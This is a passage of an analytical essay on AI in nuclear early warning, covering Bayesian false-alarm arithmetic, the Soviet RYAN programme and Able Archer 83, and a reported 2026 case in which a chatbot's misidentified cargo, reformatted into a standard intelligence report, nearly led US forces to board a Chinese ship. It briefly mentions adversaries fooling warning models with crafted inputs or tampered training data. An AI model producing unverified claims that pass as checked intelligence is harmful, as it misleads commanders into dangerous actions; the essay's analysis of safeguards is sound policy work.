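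$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.9801}{0.000001 \times 0.9801 + 0.999999 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.09$$

With this shared fault, two alarms mean about a 9% chance of attack, because both sensors would give a false alarm together about every 11 years. If the sensors were independent, that would happen about once in 11,000 years. Even if the sensors share only one false alarm in a hundred, two alarms mean about a 49% chance of attack.

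A shared fault of this kind is called a common-mode failure, and running both sensors' data through one AI model can easily create one. A faulty software update or a bad assumption from the model's training can affect both the satellite and radar results. A model that combines the data as they arrive can also, by design, let one result influence the other. Once the satellite data suggest a launch, the model may interpret a doubtful radar track as a missile. That can be sensible when the satellite is right, but the radar result is no longer an independent check. Officers who saw the two results agree might believe they had 99% certainty when the evidence supported 9% or less.

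Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, applies a similar argument to November 1979, when simulated attack data reached NORAD's live display. He thinks an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, since a realistic exercise supplies everything the sensors would report in a real attack. This depends on where the simulated data enter the system. In 1979 the direct lines from the satellites and radars still showed no launches, so a model would have received evidence against an attack only if it read those lines and not just NORAD's processed data.

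### How bad intelligence makes a false alarm convincing

Suppose that the sensors work exactly as before, but faulty ISR has persuaded leaders that the chance of an attack in the next hour is one in a thousand, when it is really one in a million. They now read a single alarm like this:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

These leaders would think the alarm was 91% likely to be real, although the true chance is still about 1%. If they received two alarms with the one-in-ten shared fault, they would put the chance at 99%, when it is actually 9%. A second source protects them only if it is independent of the first and their starting estimate is roughly right.

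Soviet officers had plenty of reason to raise that estimate in September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September after mistaking it for an American spy plane, and Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of an American first strike through a programme called RYAN. Chatham House argues that such fears made the satellite warning more credible than it would have been at other times. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension, but a superior who had spent the month reading RYAN reports could have interpreted the same alarm quite differently.

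### Learning from attacks that have never happened

A machine learning program has plenty of missile launches to learn from. American satellites detected every Scud that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Forden, and militaries regularly test larger missiles. But no country has fired nuclear missiles at a nuclear-armed rival. A program can therefore learn from real data what a launch looks like, but not what distinguishes the start of a nuclear war. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so a program that labelled them all false would have made no errors.

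*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025) adds that data from nuclear crises are scarce and differ from peacetime data. A model trained on data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis might miss or misread signals when forces were on alert. Harmless events can be rare too. Forden thinks the September 1983 alignment may have been the first since Oko entered service the year before, so the satellites' own records may have held no earlier example.

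Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a model trained on simulations learns their designers' assumptions. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the model might classify five as a false alarm, as Petrov did. That would have been right in 1983 but could be disastrous in a real limited strike. Simulated sensor noise is also likely to leave out whatever the designers haven't thought of, such as clouds that briefly reflect sunlight into a satellite's sensors near the equinox. Good results on simulated tests would then be weak evidence of how the model would perform in a situation its designers hadn't anticipated, because the same people's assumptions shaped both the training and the test.

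The false alarm rate in the formula describes accidents, so it does not account for deliberate deception. Two unrelated accidents rarely coincide, but an adversary can try to mislead both sensors at once, using methods such as the crafted inputs or tampered training data that Horowitz and colleagues warned of. An adversary is perhaps more likely to try to hide a real attack than to fake one, since a country gains little by making a nuclear rival believe missiles are coming. If a filter learned to ignore bright points whenever the sun was in a certain position, an attacker who knew this could launch at that time. But a third party might want to provoke a war between two others, and decoys that fooled ISR could raise leaders' expectation of an attack before any missile sensor was involved.

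### How much better classification would help

Better classification could have prevented the 1983 alarm, though not the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields are predictable, so a program could learn to predict reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, and engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Forden and his co-authors write that more than 15 years of operation also gave Russia an enviable database of natural phenomena. Machine learning is well suited to using such records. Messmer, like Horowitz and colleagues, thinks AI could also give leaders more time.

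The same formula shows how much a lower false alarm rate would help. The table gives the implied chance of attack in each situation, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| False alarms per sensor | One alarm | Two alarms, one false alarm in ten shared | One alarm, as seen by leaders who start from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours (14 months) | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| One in 100,000 hours (11 years) | 9% | 49% | 99% |
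| One in 1,000,000 hours (114 years) | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

With a tenfold improvement, officers would face a false alarm from each sensor about every 11 years instead of every 14 months, and a real warning would be easier to believe. But an alarm from a single sensor would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven, so it would remain a poor basis for a launch.

The middle column assumes that the improvement removes shared and unshared false alarms equally. If the new software removes only the nine in ten that affect one sensor at a time, each sensor's false alarm rate still falls tenfold. But every remaining false alarm then affects both sensors, so the chance that an attack is real when both sound an alarm is still 9%. If the improvement comes from using one model for both sensors, it could even add shared faults while each sensor's false alarm rate falls. The last column shows that,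 for leaders misled by bad intelligence, the improvement makes false alarms rarer but even more convincing.

An improvement this large would also be hard to prove. If false alarms occur at random, testers need about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours. Replaying old recordings through new software would be much faster, but it would test the software only on the years and conditions that the recordings cover. Petrov doubted Oko partly because it was new and often failed. An officer whose system had given no false alarms for a decade would have less reason to doubt an alarm, and automation bias would make doubting it even harder.

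## RYAN, the Soviet computer model for predicting a nuclear attack

The KGB, the Soviet security service, intended RYAN to give strategic warning of a nuclear attack while the West was still preparing it, whereas the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were about missiles supposedly in flight. RYAN is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents add a V for "surprise". From 1979, KGB staff ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power. Officers abroad watched for a long list of signs that an attack was coming. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) dates the wider intelligence alert to 1981.

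*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990) gives the fullest account of the model. The board, which advises the US president on intelligence, held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials but never learned what the model's individual data elements were. The list of signs is better documented because researchers have found KGB and East German files on it.

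### The score

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack by surprise if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, so they expected a measure of relative strength to also serve as a warning. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that it could no longer assess relative strength without a computer. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

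The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

| Soviet rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual rating by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Advisory Board's report also contains a claim, from a redacted source, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and it could not say how much the results influenced the Politburo. It suspected that a numerical rating appealed to the leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

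Even a perfect version of this model would have measured Soviet power relative to the United States, not American intentions. A stagnating Soviet economy, which required no decision in Washington, would lower the rating just as an American arms build-up would. The analysts had assumed, before they entered any data, that the United States would attack if the Soviet Union became weaker, so no result from the model could count against that assumption.

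### The signs of an attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was preparing for war. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London office a permanent order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Officers had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

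The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows what the agency was looking for. Political signs included a full car park at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, cancelled trips, and officials unexpectedly leaving a dinner at the same time. Military signs included missile submarines hurrying out of port, bans on leave, and crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

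Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no evidence in these files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would signal an attack. The 40,000 weights belonged to the balance-of-power model, and it is unclear how the two parts of RYAN were connected.

A count of indicators is hard to interpret without weights or a record of normal conditions. If, for illustration, each of the 226 indicators had a one in twenty chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any fortnight, about eleven would appear in an ordinary fortnight. One event could also trigger several indicators at once. Jones, a historian of the period, notes that a large NATO exercise would bring troop flights from America, protective suits and changes in military communications, each of which matched an entry in the catalogue. The KGB tried to allow for exercises in one entry, which excluded unusual staff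 activity during large exercises, but another entry treated units staying in training areas "under the pretext" of an exercise as a sign of attack.

Jones also argues that the full list looks more rational than the extracts released first. For example, the watchers had correctly identified the president's airborne command posts.

### How requested reports became evidence

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, called RYAN a "vicious circle" of collection and assessment. The Advisory Board describes how it worked in his office:

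1. Headquarters told officers what preparations for an attack would look like and set a deadline for reports.
2. Officers sent whatever matched. None of the London officers who did most of this work believed an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken.
3. The reports lost their context on the way. In March 1984 the office sent Moscow a story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. It came from a British newspaper but arrived as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance".
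4. Headquarters added the reports to its RYAN data and took them as support for its fears.
5. It then asked for more. The London office had reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised this report as especially interesting.

A report is evidence of an attack only if an officer is more likely to send it when an attack is coming than when it isn't. Suppose that an officer ordered to report worrying signs finds something to send 95% of the time if an attack is coming and 90% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each report should multiply the odds of an attack by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If headquarters thinks officers report only what truly alarms them, it might multiply the odds by ten instead. After three reports, it would have raised the odds a thousandfold instead of by a factor of about 1.2, and a false satellite alarm would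 then look far more convincing.

American agencies may have added to the confusion. The Advisory Board quotes the FBI as noting that some double agents had passed the Soviets material that could be read as showing plans for a pre-emptive attack.

The board writes that trivial stories from open sources got into the RYAN database, but it does not show that a blood drive ever changed the Soviet rating. The East German files mention software problems that, as far as Fischer can tell, nobody solved. The circular reasoning is therefore better documented among people than in the computer. Headquarters asked for bad news and then treated its arrival as confirmation. A working computer could have made this worse, because a reader who sees a single score cannot tell that part of it came from a newspaper.

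### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they tested new communication procedures and simulated the move from normal readiness through several stages of alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. On 8 or 9 November, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, though no such alert existed. He took the telegram to imply that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

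The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. The Soviet military flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than in earlier years. It also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, put aircraft on 30 minutes' readiness and grounded other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The board thought some forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike, but it conceded that the depth of the fear was hard to gauge and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to, and it criticised US intelligence for dismissing the danger too confidently in its 1984 estimates.

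Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives in former Soviet-bloc countries to argue that NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 was not a near miss. He describes RYAN that year as a research project that nobody would have trusted with a decision about war. About a month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions on the programme had yet to be made. The claim that RYAN made Able Archer look like an attack comes from Gordievsky, and no researcher has found the telegram he described.

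The behaviour of Soviet leaders also supports Miles. The Politburo held an emergency session after the Korean airliner incident in September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise never came up. East German officers knew the script in advance, and their best agent at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A member of the Soviet General Staff recalled that the military listened to NATO's nuclear-release channels and expected to recognise a real order. Miles dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the players moved on to simulated nuclear use. A country that feared a real attack would have stayed on guard that day. The board says the alert ended by 11 November, which would weaken that argument.

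*¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) uses East German reports and also finds that the central role often given to RYAN in November 1983 is "probably wrong". By contrast, a National Security Archive posting, republished by History News Network, presents Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's description of RYAN and argues that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Such worries would not by themselves show that Soviet leaders thought a particular exercise was cover for starting a war.

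Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a strike. His case is weaker on whether some commanders were frightened, because much of it depends on officials' later recollections and the most relevant Russian archives remain closed. He accepts that the Soviet military took some unusual steps but explains them as ordinary signalling during a large NATO exercise.

If Miles is right, RYAN did little harm in 1983 partly because few people believed in it. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time".

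### Days of warning

In December 2020 the US military began testing software for the same kind of job. NORTHCOM, the command that defends North America, tested AI-enabled alerts about "peer-level threat movements", meaning those of major rivals, in the first of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, a digital table-top exercise. STRATCOM, the US nuclear command, also took part. All 11 US combatant commands joined the third experiment in July 2021.

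General Glen VanHerck, who led both NORTHCOM and NORAD, said the tools could give warning far earlier: "not minutes and hours. I'm talking days". According to Defense Daily, software analyses the data from one sensor, and if the data pass a set threshold, another sensor collects more detail, for example by photographing the place from a satellite. VanHerck told Breaking Defense that earlier and better options could help leaders avoid a war. In The Watch (2021), he said that seeing days ahead creates "decision space" and gives commanders "deterrence options".

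The experiments took place, and the software produced alerts that several commands could see at once. It is less clear whether the software can predict an adversary's actions. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* describes such foresight as something the tools could "someday" offer, although VanHerck said the tools were already available. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the series in 2023.

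Spotting a movement early is easier than knowing what it means. A submarine crew loading supplies may be preparing for an attack, an exercise or a routine patrol, and the adversary's leaders may not have decided yet. To show that alerts predict anything, the developers would have to publish how many they issued, how many came before the predicted event and how many events they missed. Companies that sell forecasts of missile launches should publish the same figures, since one correct forecast means little unless the wrong ones are also listed. They could build a track record on missile tests, but not on preparations for a nuclear attack.

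The American design avoids some of RYAN's faults. Its images come from cameras rather than from officers who might send alarming reports to please their superiors, and a second sensor can show that the first alert was wrong. Nobody in Moscow seems to have made a comparable check on the blood donors. But a military that points more sensors at a suspicious place will find more oddities there simply because it is looking harder. If engineers retrained the software on the alerts that commanders had found most interesting, they would repeat what Moscow did when it praised its London office.

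### When the other side responds

A few days of warning, instead of the few minutes on Blair's timeline, would give leaders time to phone their counterparts, ask what a movement was for and wait for more photographs. Good intelligence can also calm people down, as the East German agent's reports from NATO did. By 1987, according to Schaefer and colleagues, even RYAN's monthly reports correctly described that year's Able Archer as a simulation.

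The danger comes from using the warning time to move forces. Suppose American software detects Russian submarines leaving port early, and commanders respond by sending out their own submarines and putting bombers on alert. Russian analysts would see what the KGB listed in 1984 as signs of an attack. If Russia then raised its own readiness, American officers would take this as proof that the first alert had been right. Both countries could misread each other's intentions even if their software tracked every movement accurately.

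A false strategic warning can last for years because it has no set end point, unlike a false missile alarm, which ends within half an hour when no missiles land. The Advisory Board thought that some Soviet leaders had expected an American attack for more than two years before the fear faded in late 1984, and KGB officers were still filing RYAN reports in April 1989.

In November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and feared the worst, but he told American forces not to raise their own readiness. The board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It wanted analysts to give leaders every serious explanation of an adversary's behaviour, and estimate how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. For an AI alert about submarines, that would mean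 comparing the harm from ignoring a real attack with the harm from treating an exercise as an attack. A phone call or a second satellite pass is sensible in both cases, but putting bombers on alert could turn an exercise into a crisis.

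## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken the claim from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The intelligence report looked like ordinary intelligence work, so its readers could not see how weak the evidence was. The KGB's London office had once misled Moscow in a similar way by sending a newspaper story as a top-priority cable.

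### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The episode began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. It came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, according to ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), an Israeli summary of the CNN story. An analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst had not noticed the error, and commanders treated the report as accurate.

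Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the CNN passage that attributes each detail to its sources. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They stopped the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship sailed on.

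The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific neither confirmed nor denied the story. Schuler writes that they did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says they declined to comment. In China, the state-run Global Times asked two experts for their views. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who wants the two countries to set up ways to keep a technical failure from becoming a security crisis. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, wants analysts to keep checking information against several sources.

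### Four unnamed sources

Everything publicly known about the episode comes from CNN's four unnamed sources. Many outlets carried the story, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they were repeating CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. Some introduced mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering the use of AI, while CNN credits officials, and Brittiney V's partisan blog post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026) adds a fifth source to CNN's four.

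The basic story is probably true. Three people gave overlapping details of the preparations, and the Pentagon had an obvious reason to deny the story if it was false. Only one source called the AI report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", so these stronger claims have less support. The story appeared six days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks that would cover AI, and the sources may have wanted to influence the debate about AI.

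CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have mistaken an industrial pump for part of a uranium enrichment plant, which a human analyst might also have done, because many such parts have both civilian and military uses. Or it may have made up an item that was not on the manifest, which anyone who read the manifest would have noticed. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, the usual word for something a language model makes up, but CNN says only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. It is not publicly known who approved the operation, whether the president knew of it, or what made officials look at the report again.

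A war with China was possible but unlikely. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident. In late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brittiney V cites, American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components meant for Iran's missile programme. No fighting with China followed, although that vessel may not have been Chinese, and the war with Iran had not yet begun. The seizure probably made the 2026 report easier to believe, because officers who knew of one real shipment had good reason to expect another.

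### How a guess became an accepted fact

The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but the commanders apparently did not, so they had more confidence in the claim than the analyst's evidence justified. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Such a report used to take hours to write, so a finished one was a sign that a trained person had thought about the evidence. Once software can do the formatting in seconds, readers can no longer infer from the format that anyone has checked the contents.

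The mix of data could also have misled readers. A report that draws on both open sources and signals intelligence can seem to rest on two kinds of evidence that agree, as when a radar confirms what a satellite has detected. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that either kind showed nuclear components by itself. The chatbot produced the identification by combining them, so the identification was a single-source input.

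A false report can also become evidence for the next one. The chatbot drew on intelligence the government already held. If a copy of the ship report stayed in those files after officials rejected it, another analyst's chatbot could retrieve it and cite it as support for a new suspicion about the same ship. It is not publicly known whether the military withdrew every copy. The KGB created the same kind of feedback loop by hand with RYAN.

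The number of people using these tools matters as much as their accuracy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Suppose analysts run 20,000 manifests a year through a chatbot, and four of the ships carry nuclear components. If the chatbot finds all four but wrongly flags one harmless cargo in a thousand, about 20 of its 24 findings would be false. Human analysts who had time for only 400 manifests, and wrongly flagged one in 200, would produce two false findings. The chatbot would therefore raise ten times as many false alarms as the analysts, even though its false alarm rate is one-fifth of theirs. It would also find shipments that the analysts would almost certainly miss, so it is worth using as long as people check its findings.

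Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, argued in August 2026 that faster, AI-enabled intelligence lets special forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. His example was the rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines that April, which required many units to coordinate closely. An intelligence official described a picture that is built from dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. An error in such a picture reaches everyone who sees it as quickly as accurate information does. Bradley worried about adversaries tampering with the data, but no one has reported that an adversary was involved in the ship episode.

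One of CNN's sources put the problem more bluntly: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

### Where a check would have stopped it

Either a provenance rule or a second source could have stopped the report well before the planes took off. The table shows the report's path from the analyst's query to the preparations for boarding.

| Step | What the next reader could see | A check that could have caught the error |
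|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers the analyst's query | An identification of the cargo | The analyst compares it with the manifest |
| AI turns the answer into a standard report | A report that looks like any other | The analyst labels the finding as AI-derived and attaches the raw data |
| The report circulates | A claim that other officers already accept | A second analyst works from the raw data without seeing the chatbot's answer |
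| Commanders prepare to board | Orders and aircraft movements | Commanders ask for evidence from outside the chatbot, such as photographs of the loading |

A label alone might not have been enough, because the analyst knew where the answer came from and still passed it on. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The requirement to trace a claim to its raw data is the more useful half of a provenance rule, because it would have made someone open the manifest. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have made a similar check. If they found the mistake in files the military already held, the same check would have worked on the day the analyst wrote the report.

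The Pentagon's rules for responsible AI already required military systems to be traceable and made personnel responsible for judging how to use them. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Requiring traceability does little if no one has to trace a particular report before acting on it.

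Another chatbot given the same files would not count as a second source, since both could misread the same ambiguous entry. An analyst who read the intercepts directly would be a better check, and port records or photographs would be better still.

The best objection to such a rule is that boarding a ship is itself a way of checking its cargo. A ship can reach port while analysts wait for a second source, so a navy that always waited would let some real shipments through. This is a good argument for acting on thin evidence when the action takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as following the ship with an aircraft or asking its owner about the cargo, but a much weaker one for sending armed troops onto a Chinese ship in the middle of a war.

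### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the same war, 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Air Force Times, citing CNN's sources, reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, based the coordinates on old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, partly because its computer systems did not exchange data. Newsweek reported in November that officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and former military leaders told Semafor that the site would have been selected in advance as a target from intelligence and satellite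 images. Palantir, whose Maven software helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, it had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the press accounts are right, a chatbot created the false claim about the ship, but the record of the Minab site was out of date before any AI used it. A rule for only AI-derived findings would not have covered the Minab error. Officers would also have needed to see how old the data were and whether anyone had corrected them.

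### How far the case applies to nuclear warning

The report was about smuggling, not an attack, and no nuclear command system was involved. The case is therefore evidence about ISR, not missile warning. The error could have affected a nuclear decision only if the boarding had gone ahead, China had responded with force, and a missile alarm had sounded during the crisis that followed. Each step was unlikely, though a false alarm would have been easier to believe in such a crisis.

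People caught the error in time, but how reassuring this is depends on why they checked. If officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the military has a working safeguard, though a late one, whereas if one person happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but few details are public. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2023) described an earlier example. On 23 October 2023, military and political leaders received reports from AI-powered systems that American troops had died in an attack on a base in Iraq or Syria, but reports from the ground showed that nobody had died. Both errors came to light because somebody checked, so known cases cannot show how often errors go unchecked.

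The officials who stopped the boarding also had time, because planes can turn back and a boarding team can wait another hour while someone reads a manifest. A president deciding whether to launch ICBMs would have only minutes, too few for anyone to trace a doubtful intelligence report to its raw data. Analysts would have to do that when the report arrived, perhaps weeks before any alarm.

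## AI in United States missile warning and shared command networks

The false report about the Chinese ship circulated on conventional military networks. The Pentagon plans to link such networks with NC3, much of which it is also replacing. Officials have said much more about their hopes for AI in this work than about what any particular software does today, so it is easy to mistake a plan for a working system.

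### What is in use, funded and intended

American early warning already uses AI, if the term includes rule-based software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises an unclassified workshop of 30 officials, academics and policy analysts, held in Washington in February 2025. The participants agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing, and gave the example of rule-based software that fuses warning data from several command centres. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which includes large language models.

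By contrast, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance images with AI. He probably means machine learning (ML), which would remove most of the conflict with the workshop. "No evidence" still seems too strong, because in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He added that people would keep authority over nuclear decisions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes Cotton's statement but finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

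Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in the same direction. He listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems, along with new missiles, bombers, submarines and NC3, as part of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for a Stockholm research institute, contains the longest public list of examples. Many of the American ones have little to do with warning. Drones photograph the skin of B-52 bombers to help mechanics, and scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models for research. The survey's examples of NC3 equipment, such as radio terminals and the president's voice conferencing system, draw on an Air Force list of places where AI might be useful.

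| Status | Early warning and NC3 | Neighbouring systems |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Rule-based software that filters sensor signals and fuses warning data | Maven's image recognition; narrow AI tools for signals intelligence |
| Funded or under test | New warning satellites and the ground software to combine their data; experimental algorithms that pick out missile tracks from clutter | Data fusion for the Pentagon's joint command network |
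| Stated intention or proposal | Machine learning to speed up human decisions at STRATCOM; AI features on future communications satellites | AI that assigns tracking jobs across American and allied radars |

### Replacing more than 200 systems

The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 NC3 systems in May 2025 and was citing 250 by August. The increase is more likely to come from different counting than from new equipment. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems.

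Much of the money is going to space-based systems. The Pentagon requested $4.7 billion for space-based missile warning in fiscal year 2025. For 2026, it requested $3.5 billion in ordinary annual funding for space-based warning and tracking, plus $9.4 billion in mandatory funding, which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills. The increase is large, though the two requests may not cover exactly the same programmes. These sums cover satellites, ground stations and software together, so the amount for AI cannot be worked out from them.

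Hays describes the main replacements. A new generation of infrared satellites will join and eventually replace the current ones, which a former STRATCOM commander called "big, fat, juicy targets" because there are so few of them. A ground programme called FORGE will process the new satellites' data. In July 2025 the Space Force awarded $2.8 billion for the first two satellites of a system that will carry nuclear orders and other strategic messages.

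The workshop participants thought that much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI in operations, which leaves time to decide where AI belongs before engineers settle the designs. But the workshop's background paper warns that AI may enter NC3 without any deliberate decision, as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. Participants knew of no official American guidance or measurements for judging a proposal to add AI. Hays notes that old analogue equipment is less exposed to some kinds of cyberattack, but that the places where old and new components meet are among the easiest to attack.

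### Warning data from uncertified satellites

The current infrared satellites have a nuclear certification. To grant it, officials test whether a system will perform exactly as intended, without introducing errors or ambiguity into nuclear command, even during an attack. The detailed rules are secret. This process works better for a few expensive satellites that change slowly than for large constellations of cheaper ones, especially when contractors keep updating the software.

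The Pentagon is now launching such constellations for missile tracking, and Hays writes that their deployment is outpacing answers about how to certify them. He thinks a detection by today's certified satellites might be enough to wake the president. He asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from uncertified satellites, and what happens to the assurance that certification provides when AI fuses both kinds of data. If an uncertified satellite contributes to a track on the display, the other satellite's certification no longer covers the whole track.

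More satellites can raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how officers use them. Suppose 100 satellites watch the same region and each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. Together they would produce one about every 100 hours, or every four days. If officers counted only alarms that a second satellite matched within the same hour, and the satellites' errors were independent, a false match would occur only about once in 20,000 hours, or just over two years. Requiring both satellites to place the launch at the same spot would make false matches much rarer still.

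The satellites would also look from different angles, so a reflection like the one that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983 would seldom produce a false detection in two of them. This advantage of the new design disappears if all 100 satellites depend on detection software with the same fault. Even without such a fault, 100 infrared satellites are only one kind of sensor, and a radar would have to supply the second kind.

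According to Hays, the Space Force has explored using AI to tell real launches from space debris and reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

### Joining nuclear command to the joint network

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and command posts across all the armed services and with allies. A commander could then see data from any service's sensors and choose any service's weapon. Integrating nuclear command and control with this network is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's published 2022 strategy.

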